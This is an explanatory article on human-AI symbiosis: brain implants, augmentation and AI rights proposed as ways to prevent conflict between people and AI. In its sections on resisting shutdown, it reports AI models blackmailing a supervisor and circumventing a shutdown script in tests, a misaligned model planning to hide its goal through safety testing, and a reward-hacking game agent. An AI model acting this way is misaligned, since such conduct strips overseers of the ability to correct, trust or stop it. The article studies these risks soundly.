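# Human-AI symbiosis: joining human minds with machines as an alternative to conflict

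## What it means to join people and machines, and what conflict this is meant to prevent

Human-AI symbiosis is a lasting close association of people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Biologists use the word "symbiosis" for any two species that live in close contact, including a parasite and its host, so the word does not imply that both sides benefit. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider applied it to computing in a 1960 paper. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the research since then, describes a long tension between Licklider's view of the computer as a teammate and the engineer Douglas Engelbart's view of it as a tool. Both men were mainly interested in what people and computers could do together.

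The idea has since acquired a second purpose, safety. Some technologists, philosophers and lawyers think that advanced AI may come into conflict with humanity, and they hope to prevent this by joining the two so closely that neither has reason to fight the other. Joining can mean a chip in the brain, software that does part of a person's thinking, or an economy in which people and AI systems stay separate but each loses if the other is harmed. The general term for the closer arrangements is coupling, which means a lasting two-way exchange between a person and an AI system in which each shapes what the other does next.

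### Where the conflict would come from

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein explain how they expect conflict between people and AI to arise. They argue that an AI system becomes a serious threat when its goals conflict with people's goals, it can reason strategically, and it has at least moderate power. They count a system as having a goal if its actions tend to bring about certain states of the world rather than others, whether or not it feels or experiences anything.

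A system's goal can differ from the one its developers intended because they train the system instead of writing the goal in directly. During training, the system tries things out, earns a numerical reward when it does something the developers like, and gradually does more of whatever earned the reward. Salib and Goldstein compare this to "guessing" what people want from the rewards alone. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. Developers rewarded an AI playing a boat-racing video game for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Researchers trained an AI to collect apples in a simple game world full of monsters, where picking up shields helped it survive. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.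 Both are harmless examples of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues ends its makers or users do not want.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it. A misaligned system that lacked it would not foresee that people might switch it off, and they could probably do so easily. The system's power also matters. People can reliably control a weak system however badly its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein give the example of GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. At the other extreme, people might pose no threat to an overwhelmingly strong system. The strategic problem arises in the wide range between, where a system has some chance of escaping human control but also something to lose by trying.

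Suppose a company owns such a system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by forty percent, it is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by eighty percent, so the company has a strong incentive to turn it off or retrain it. Either action would stop the system from achieving its current goals, which gives it an incentive to resist. Signs of resistance give the company, and perhaps the government, more reason to act quickly.

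Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they needed to be. Suppose, for illustration, that lasting peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1 to each, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side is peaceful (4 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. A promise of peace would help only if the other side could rely on it, but under current law an AI system is property, which its owner may alter or destroy at will.

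Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two single players, a simplification they acknowledge and borrow from studies of war between states. They also point out that conflict can arise without misalignment. Two groups of people with incompatible aims could each build an AI that serves them faithfully, and the two AIs would then be at odds.

### Why an AI might resist being switched off or changed

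The usual explanation for the system's resistance does not require it to have anything like a fear of death. A system whose only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked, for example, would fail at that goal if someone switched it off, so staying on is useful to it. The same holds if the goal is to prove theorems or to win at chess. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the general point that a disabled system makes no further progress toward almost any objective. Retraining poses the same problem, because a system with a new goal will no longer work toward the old one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it "instrumental convergence", meaning that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones.

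In symbols, the system compares two courses of action given its history so far, $h$. One, $\pi_{\text{cont}}$, keeps it running, and the other, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$, accepts interruption. Its goal favours continuing when

$$V(\pi_{\text{cont}} \mid h) > V(\pi_{\text{stop}} \mid h),$$

where $V$ is the value of the expected results by the system's own standard, with all costs counted. How often should we expect the inequality to hold? *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem on this. The agent in its example can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right that leaves it better placed, or shut down for good. For "most" reward functions, going right is at least as good as going left, and either is at least as good as shutting down. The intuition is a matter of counting. If an agent could come to rest in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and we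 shuffled ten different rewards among them in every possible way, "off" would come out best only one time in ten.

None of this shows that a real system will resist being shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the task may already be complete, another system may be ready to take over, or the goal may give weight to safety and to authorised interruption. Even a system that "prefers" to continue must have learned to act on that preference and have some way to affect the switch. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the related objection that an AI may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, so the fact that staying on serves one of them does not settle what the system will do. The argument that it will resist shutdown needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts.

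Experiments offer some evidence that AI models can resist shutdown. In one, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The most comprehensive test that Thorstad reviews is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

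Thorstad thinks this falls well short of showing that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, and most of the resistance came from a single model. A team at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to shut themselves down. They also stopped when told that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. The tests do seem to show that an assigned task gives a system some reason to keep going, and that a clear enough instruction can outweigh it. The argument also predicts this weaker result.

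People respond to possible resistance from AI systems by testing them before use, monitoring them afterwards, and restricting what they can reach. These measures are sensible, but a system that reasons strategically can take them into account. When Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude to see how it would behave under safety testing, the model's written reasoning included a plan to hide its true goal until it had passed. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a Japanese-led statement of 2025, warns that one-sided control of this kind may lose its effect as AI grows more general and autonomous. If it does, people and AI systems could become adversaries with incompatible aims, each on guard against the other. Proposals for joining people and machines aim to prevent or end such a conflict.

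### How closely a person and a machine can be coupled

Coupling can be measured in more than one way. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places human-machine pairs along three dimensions: how sophisticated the AI is, how much control the person keeps over the interaction, and how rich and persistent the flow of information between them is. For most purposes, a rough five-step scale is enough.

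The loosest way to join a person and a machine is occasional tool use. For example, someone on holiday photographs a menu, reads the translation and puts the phone away. The person decides when each exchange starts and ends.

The next step is the constant assistant, which sorts a person's messages, keeps their calendar and points out clashing appointments without being asked. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, treats this ability to act unprompted as one of the main differences between AI systems and older machines, which act only on instruction. Solé and colleagues class language models as "co-operative" partners when people use them as collaborators, and stress that such cooperation lasts only while the two sides' goals overlap.

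An even closer joining is one in which an AI does part of a person's reasoning. For example, someone might spend weeks working out with a chatbot how to care for an ageing parent. The chatbot keeps track of the options and suggests considerations, while the person sets the priorities and rejects some of the suggestions. By the end it may be hard to say which of them worked out the answer. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) uses the term "symbiotic cognition" for a person and an AI that divide the mental work and constrain each other in this way.

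The last two steps involve a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident paralysed from the neck down, has an implant that reads. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive the device made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh in *LIFE* magazine, reports that a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. A program called a decoder works out from that activity which movement he intends and turns it into a command, so he can move a cursor or play chess on a laptop by thinking about it. The technology is still experimental. In November 2026, Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's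 Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's work and that US regulators had just allowed the company to begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device.

An implant that writes sends signals into the brain by stimulating neurons. Neuralink's planned device for blind people, Blindsight, is meant to stimulate the visual cortex directly, so that someone without working eyes could, say, make out a doorway. An implant that both reads and writes can form a loop. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes the AI and the brain in such a loop as continuously influencing each other, which may over time rewire neural circuits. When people talk about merging, they usually mean this step, with person and AI coupled so tightly that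 they are said to form one agent.

The scale measures physical closeness better than influence. An implant that moves a cursor may affect its owner's opinions less than a chatbot they consult every evening. Solé and colleagues accordingly put tightly coupled users of language models in the same "integrated" class as future BCI users, and divide that class by whether the person can still monitor, interpret and rein in what the coupled system does. When that ability breaks down, for instance because a lonely user has become attached to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them, the coupling amplifies mistakes and delusions instead of correcting them.

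### Four ways that coupling might prevent conflict

The proposals rely on four mechanisms for preventing conflict, because closeness alone does not explain why anyone would stop fighting. Each mechanism acts on a different part of the conflict described above.

The identity route aims to prevent conflict by making people and AI a single agent, or at least a single team, so that there is no separate party left to fight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took this line in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, reasoning that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thought that even a close friendship with a chatbot might count as a merge. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes a version without implants, in which an AI would build up so much shared history and so many shared projects with a particular person that it would protect that person as part of itself. *AI as Part of Self* is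 close to this route, since it recasts safety as keeping the two halves of a coupled mind coordinated.

In the parity route, humans and AI remain separate parties, but people keep pace with AI in ability so that it can neither ignore nor overpower them. Musk's case for Neuralink depends mainly on this idea. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he worried that to a fast enough AI, a conversation with a human would be "like talking to a tree", and he wants implants to speed up the human side of the conversation. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared humanity's possible future to that of the apes, which smarter primates pushed into small corners of the world. Proposals to augment people with better tools and no surgery also take the parity route when their supporters offer them as protection against AI.

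Under the dependence route, people and AI may stay unequal and entirely separate, but each needs the other and so loses by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would create this need through trade, by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. In the made-up example above, suppose that years of trade raise the value of peace from 3 to 6. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 4, so peace is now the better choice, although each side must still expect the other to stay peaceful. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* also fits this route because it calls for humans and AIs to protect each other's well-being. *Eigenism* partly fits, because an AI bound up with one person's life would lose something it could not replace. Musk also touches on dependence when he suggests that AI might need humans as a "source of will".

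The information route would reduce the clash of goals itself by helping machines learn more accurately what people want. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces OpenAI's funding for a brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded. It describes such interfaces as a more direct way for people to express intent, which OpenAI expects AI to help interpret. OpenAI presents this as a way to make technology more useful and does not mention conflict. The connection to safety comes from Salib and Goldstein's account of training. If systems acquire the wrong goals because they have to infer what people want from limited rewards, a richer signal would leave them less to infer.

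## The case for merging through brain implants

Predictions that people will merge with AI are older than the companies now working on it. According to the magazine Nautilus, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that human and artificial intelligence would combine into powerful hybrid brains by 2045, and thought this an inevitable stage of human evolution. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both expect AI to become far more capable than people, and have argued that people will fare better if they merge with it than if they stay separate.

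### Altman's argument for one team

The argument of Altman's short 2017 essay has three premises:

1. People will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first.
2. If two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, because only one of them can be.
3. A single team whose members all care about each other's well-being would avoid this conflict.

Altman concludes that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative is that humanity serves as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fades away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

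Most of the essay supports the first premise. Altman argues that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them, and that only arrogance and a lack of imagination make people think they will never build anything smarter than themselves. He says much less about the second premise, which matters only if AI will want to be dominant. The instrumental convergence argument might give a reason to expect this, since power is useful for many goals, but Thorstad's objection that a system may have other goals that outweigh gaining power would then apply.

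The third premise depends on what a merge is, and Altman uses the word to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He expects the merge to be gradual and so hard to notice, and in 2017 he thought it had begun a few years earlier. In his view, phones already directed what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. Because people also kept improving the algorithms, the two were changing each other.

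These examples make it easier to believe that a merge is happening, but harder to believe that it will produce a team. Altman writes that the algorithms pursue whatever goals their creators set, that he became "extremely addicted to the internet", and that his attention span suffered. He was closely coupled to his social media feed, but the feed did not serve his well-being. His version of the argument relies on identity, but he does not defend the premise that growing closer makes the two sides care about each other.

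### Musk's argument for a faster connection

Tim Urban gives the fullest account of Musk's reasoning in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, based partly on 2017 interviews with Musk. Musk thinks of the mind in layers. The limbic system produces urges and emotions such as hunger and fear, and the cortex reasons and plans. Phones and computers already form a third, digital layer, but it is poorly connected to the other two. He thinks the connection has too little bandwidth, the amount of information it can carry each second, especially for output, because someone using a phone is "moving two thumbs very slowly".

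Musk argues that this slowness makes AI more dangerous. If talking to people takes too long, an AI will work without them. It will then be a separate and much more intelligent party whose goals may conflict with people's interests, and Musk thinks that the more "other" it is, the more likely it is to turn on them. He expects that with a fast enough connection, the AI would no longer be "other" and would relate to the cortex much as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

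Urban explains this by comparing it to how people talk about themselves. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" and does not attribute the hunger to the limbic system. Musk expects that a person whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise think "I got it", and that disagreeing with the AI would feel like inner conflict. Urban admits that the idea made sense to him one night, but by the next day the AI again seemed like something separate that he would be communicating with.

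Even if Musk is right about how the AI would feel, the AI would not necessarily share the person's interests. Urban's own essay has a good counterexample. The limbic system makes people eat a ninth sweet in a row because it evolved when calories were scarce, even though the part of the brain that plans ahead opposes it. The two conflict despite belonging to the same person. In 2021 the pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, added that the limbic system is a poor model for an AI layer, because it is not a planner with its own goals that is more intelligent than the cortex.

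Musk has a second argument, which would hold even if the AI never felt like part of anyone. He imagines "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who decide about the future together. In his comparison, a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster, but if everyone came from Krypton, nobody would have a special advantage. Spreading the power of AI among billions of people would make it harder for one person, or one rogue system, to dominate the rest. This parity route assumes that nearly everyone who wants a connection can get a similar one, and that AI systems connected to people are about as strong as those that are not.

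The case for merging also assumes that the connection arrives in time. Musk told Urban that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface, and he estimated that people without disabilities could be using one in eight to ten years. That period ends in 2027, and Neuralink has only just received permission for its first pivotal trial. Musk expected people who fail to merge to live like house cats, which he called "a good outcome".

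Musk still makes the argument about bandwidth. *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese news item from 每经网, reports on a September interview in which he named biological enhancement as a promising field for the next decade. He said that even a friendly AI that wanted to serve people would find them too slow, because a person communicates at about 100 bits per second at most and a computer at trillions. He expects any technology that speeds people up to improve the alignment between people and machines. On his figures, a computer is at least ten billion times faster, so an implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave a gap of ten million to one. Urban raised a similar doubt in 2017, and Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

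In other recent interviews, Musk has looked mainly to an AI's values, rather than to implants, to keep people safe. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that people are unlikely to keep control of machines a million times smarter than they are, according to a Chinese digest, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expected such machines to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He thought an AI trained to be curious and seek the truth would protect humanity because it would find human civilisation worth keeping. In December, according to a second digest, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that people may be only the boot program for digital superintelligence, although he remains on the human team. The image is close to Altman's from 2017. If a curious AI would protect people anyway, they do not need implants to be safe from it. Otherwise,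 a fast connection has to give them some influence over it, and Musk has not explained how it would.

### What a merged system might consist of

niplav looked for a clear public explanation of how merging would work and found none, which seemed worrying because Musk had founded a company on the idea. niplav's post therefore sets out some possibilities. A person with a brain-computer interface could supply an AI system with values, reasoning or choices.

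Supplying values is the most straightforward. The AI describes several outcomes, the interface picks up how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI looks for the plan most likely to bring about the highest-rated outcomes. If an AI were planning how to rebuild a flooded town, for example, a resident would look at the possible new towns, and her reactions would become part of the AI's reward. A more ambitious version would skip the ratings and read her values directly from the part of the brain that holds them. niplav doubts that this is possible, because the brain probably does not store what a person ultimately wants separately from what she wants as a means to something else, or from her habits.

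To have people supply reasoning, developers would identify the part of the AI most likely to cause trouble, such as the one that makes long-term plans, and give its job to people with implants. The AI would then make only short-term plans. In another version, people would do all the reasoning about other people, so that the AI never had to build a model of how humans think.

Supplying choices means the person can overrule whatever the AI is about to do. niplav thinks this would not work on its own. An AI with different goals has the same reason to remove a person's veto as to disable an off switch.

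These proposals work in different ways. The flooded town is an example of the information route, because the AI learns more about what people want. An AI that cannot plan ahead without a person depends on that person, but only until someone builds a system with its own planner. A veto prevents conflict only if the person can keep it. In all of these proposals, a person and an AI exchange signals and could still disagree, so none of them by itself creates the single agent that Altman and Musk have in mind.

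niplav also considers a more modest benefit. A person with a fast connection might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it starts to go wrong, for example when it tries to hide information in an innocent-looking message. This would help people supervise AI, and it does not require them to become part of it.

### Using brain data to teach AI what people value

*Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a 2021 post by Robbo on the forum LessWrong, divides uses of brain-computer interfaces in AI safety into three categories, taken from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Enhancement means making people more capable, for example by letting them hold eleven things in mind at once instead of about seven, so that smarter researchers might make AI safer. Merging is what Altman and Musk propose, though Robbo writes that it is unclear what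 this means and that people working on AI safety mostly dislike it as a strategy. Alignment aid means recording brain activity and using it to train AI systems to pursue what people want.

Alignment aid requires much less of the technology than merging does. The interface only has to read from the brain, and it may not need surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG), for example, records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. But sensors outside the skull cannot pick out individual neurons, and the post does not specify how much detail the method would need.

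When someone spends half an hour answering questions on a computer, the developers normally get a few pages of text. A sensor worn during the session would also record the person's brain activity as they read, hesitate and decide. The post, which draws on conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes several ways to use this record.

The first is imitation. Developers already train models to produce the sentences a person would produce. They could also train a model to reproduce some of the person's brain signals, or give it the signals as extra input and train it to produce only the sentences. A model that imitates text alone may arrive at the same words in a completely inhuman way. The hope is that a model trained on both text and brain signals would have to think more like the person.

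Brain data could also make approval more informative. In many training methods, a person approves or rejects a model's answer, which gives the model very little information. Her brain's reaction contains more, but researchers first have to work out what the signals mean. They could show people various things, record their brain activity and ask what they felt, then train a decoder on the results. The decoder could then interpret her reactions to new answers, and its output would become part of the model's reward. One commenter on the post suggested scoring an answer for how funny, gross or exciting it is all at once, since nobody can report on fifteen feelings simultaneously. The same commenter warned that some of the relevant areas are deep in the brain and may be hard to record.

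The most commonly suggested use is value learning, in which an AI works out a person's values from evidence. Behaviour usually fits more than one explanation. A man who turns down a slice of cake may dislike cake, be on a diet, or think there isn't enough for everyone. An AI that sees only the refusal cannot tell which, and may misjudge what he wants next time. If brain recordings showed that he wanted the cake, the AI could at least rule out the first explanation. In general, brain data would narrow the range of values a person might have. The post gives little detail on how to do this, because that depends on how the brain represents value, which researchers would first have to understand much better.

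Alignment aid works by supplying information and has the clearest connection to the causes of conflict. The AI in the boat-racing game went wrong because its reward did not capture what the developers wanted, and richer feedback could help with that kind of mistake. Such feedback would less clearly help with the AI that kept collecting shields, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. An AI could also know what people value without being motivated by it, and the post does not show that better data would produce that motivation.

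We also do not know whether brain data is worth collecting. The post calls the proposals "very sketchy" and asks whether they would work better than having people rate answers from one to ten. Facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate also reveal how someone is reacting, but the safety researchers Robbo spoke to knew of no work that used them. This was partly because text was cheaper and looked more promising. Another commenter thought that extra data could make some systems less safe. In one design, an AI treats a person's corrections as evidence of what she wants, so it has a reason to accept them as long as she knows something about her wishes that it does not. If it could predict her perfectly, it would learn nothing new from her correction and might ignore her.

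### Buterin's version and others like it

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports brain implants because he opposes the kind of government that could prevent superintelligent AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that someone will eventually build such an AI unless a world government is powerful enough to stop every small group with laptops. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he predicted that all kinds of people would try to seize that government's powers for partisan ends, and that it might also block useful technologies. But if nobody can prevent superintelligence, people working with their hands and ordinary tools will face something that thinks a thousand times faster than they do, so Buterin wants to "accelerate humans and make ourselves stronger".

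Buterin's first step is brain-computer interfaces. They would cut the time a person and a computer take to respond to each other from seconds to milliseconds, and make it easier to ask for facts or have the computer carry out a plan. Later steps would improve the brain biologically and perhaps upload minds, which means running them on computers. FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* reports that he considers this route safer because people could take part in each decision an AI makes, and so keep some "meaningful agency" over the world. He wants a future that is both superintelligent and humane, in which people are more than household animals, as the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog puts it. By that standard, a future in which people live like Musk's contented house cat would be a failure. Buterin returns to agency in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026),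 a conversation that also covers the risk of relying on AI too much.

Buterin's version aims for parity between people and AI, but he does not defend the premise that a connected person could keep up. A faster connection would get a person's thoughts to the computer sooner, but would not by itself make the person think faster. If someone had to approve each decision, they would still slow down an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, and a competitor could get ahead by leaving the person out. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that people also often object that his plans might suit a world with fifty years to prepare but not one with five.

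The technologist Trent McConaghy expects this kind of competition and plans for it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, he discusses an essay that presents brain-computer interfaces as a pragmatic way to compete with superintelligence. In a set of slides, he describes how, once ordinary people have the devices, market forces and the risk from AI would push them from a mixture of biology and silicon to silicon alone, making implants a temporary stage. This would deal with the speed problem only if a mind on a chip were still the person who had the implant, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be.

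Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from 2024, makes a milder case. It treats the merge as a spectrum and concentrates on devices that need no surgery. Its author's earphones already soften some outside noises selectively, and future ones might contain EEG sensors. The essay compares AI to writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and so made longer chains of reasoning possible. It also argues that both sides might gain from merging, because much of what people know is tacit, and they can use it but would struggle to write it down. An AI with access to brain data could draw on this knowledge, and might express what someone wants better than they could themselves. This argument belongs to the information route, but the essay's main reason for merging is parity, because people who don't merge may be unable to keep up with the inventions and complexity that AI will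 produce. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether merging would be enough. It also argues that merging should be a personal choice, and raises the concern that people who refuse may be unable to opt out.

### What the companies say they are for

In a 2016 interview quoted in Robbo's post, Musk said that if everyone who wanted to could merge with AI, this would "solve the control problem", because people would collectively be the AI. Neuralink's stated mission, as quoted in the blog post *Humanity 2.0*, is instead to build a general brain interface that will "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today" and "unlock human potential tomorrow". In June 2026, The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* reported similar remarks circulating on social media under Musk's name. They promised speech for people who cannot talk, sight for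 people who have lost their eyes or optic nerves, and walking for paralysed people, with "superhuman cybernetic abilities" to follow one day. Clinical trials can test the medical aims, but a trial in which a paralysed man moves a cursor does not show whether the same implant would make a superintelligent AI less dangerous to him.

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, whose name recalls his essay. The company began as a project inside Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that uses ultrasound to image the brain. Merge Labs announced its first large funding round in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives the total as $250 million or $252 million, depending on the report, and lists OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the investors. Altman's co-founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro,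 Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. According to OpenAI, Altman takes part "in a personal capacity", and the *Financial Times* had reported in August 2025 that he would not invest his own money.

Merge Labs wants to avoid placing implants in brain tissue and plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Its long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI gives commercial and practical reasons for investing. It expects brain-computer interfaces to offer anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and it will work with the company on AI models for scientific research. Because brain signals are limited and noisy, a user would depend on an AI system to convey what they want, including when they want to tell an AI system to stop.

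## The case for augmenting people without implants

People already think with machines through a keyboard and a screen. Since 1960, researchers have argued that better tools of this kind could join human and machine thinking closely without surgery. This approach, called augmentation, makes a person more capable but leaves them a distinct agent who directs the tools. Its first proponents were not trying to avoid a conflict with AI, so whether their ideas would help with that is a separate question.

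### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his model from the fig tree, which only one kind of wasp pollinates. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together that closely. He contrasted this with systems in which the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye, and with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where people did whatever was left over.

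Nobody could work with a computer this way in 1960. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints twenty feet of numbers. By then the battle is over. The commander also has to know in advance exactly what to ask, although finding the right question is often the hard part.

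To find out how a computer might help, Licklider kept a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but each measured the noise differently. He spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that one person was a poor sample and hoped he was not typical.

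His figure implies a limit on how much such a partnership can speed up work. If a computer had done the 85 percent instantly, he would have finished in 15 percent of the time, almost seven times as fast. A better computer could not have made him any faster unless he also handed over some of the remaining 15 percent, which was his own thinking.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle rare situations for which the program has no routine. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests the models against data, runs simulations and plots graphs. It can also help, in a secondary role, to recognise patterns and judge what is relevant.

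Licklider did not expect this division of labor to last. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

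The fig tree and the insect that pollinates it show how dependence can keep the peace, since each would lose by harming the other. But the computer in Licklider's paper depends on the person only for instructions, and he expected it to need fewer of them over time. An AI that could do the human share of the work would no longer depend on people, just as a fig tree would no longer depend on the insect if it could spread its pollen another way.

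Licklider also saw that people give computers a list of steps but give each other goals. Someone driving from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, does not start with a specification of every turn. Licklider hoped that computers would learn to work from goals as well, and modern AI systems do. They are much easier to work with as a result, but they can also have the misaligned goals that Salib and Goldstein describe.

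### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Two years after Licklider's paper, Engelbart asked in *Augmenting Human Intellect* where people's existing abilities come from. Someone with a normal brain who grew up without cars or libraries could not drive through traffic or request a book, because they would lack the artifacts, language, methods and training. Engelbart treated the person and all of these as one system, which he called H-LAM/T (a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained). He thought researchers should study and redesign the system as a whole.

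Douglas Engelbart used an imaginary typewriter to show how one new tool can change many parts of a person's work. The typewriter has a stylus that copies any passage the writer runs it over. At first it only saves some typing. But a writer who can rearrange old drafts so easily can start by putting thoughts down in any order and sort them out afterwards. She can then handle more complicated arguments, and may start keeping files she would never have bothered with before.

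Engelbart also tried the reverse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, hurried writing had to be larger, and the writer's arm soon got tired. He suggested that if this had been the only way to write, people would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer long arguments, and might have ended up with a very different society.

Engelbart was willing to call his goal "intelligence amplification", but he did not think that tools raise a person's native intelligence. In his view, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tools. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, composing, copying and distributing, and something has to decide when to do each. Engelbart called this the executive capability and said it came from things like habit, strategy, prejudice and intuition. He evidently had a person in mind, but an AI that plans and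 supervises its own work now has much of this capability. The whole system can therefore become more intelligent while the person in it decides less, which is awkward for anyone who wants the person to stay in charge.

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, Engelbart (1963) explained that he thought the work was urgent because the complexity of humanity's problems was growing even faster than its population and output. He wanted people to keep pace with those problems, whereas those who now offer augmentation as protection against AI want people to keep pace with AI, which is the parity route. That is harder, because the tools that make people stronger are also what they have to keep up with.

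Some of Engelbart's successors rely on human control instead. Xu defends "human-centered AI", in which people keep the leading role and make the final decisions however capable the system becomes. Like the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, he worries that designers who think of AI as a teammate may build systems that people cannot control. Keeping the final decision in human hands is a sensible rule for designers, but Xu's approach does not include a way to enforce it if a system has reasons to evade it.

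### When a tool counts as part of a mind

Engelbart thought that intelligence belonged to the whole system, but he did not claim that the pencil was part of anyone's mind. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that some tools are. (A footnote explains that their names appear in order of how strongly they believe it.)

Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape ninety degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would say the implant is part of this player's thinking. The button does the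 same job, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. But we cannot assume that the mind ends at the skull, because that is the question at issue.

The general rule is known as the parity principle. When part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory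 does for her.

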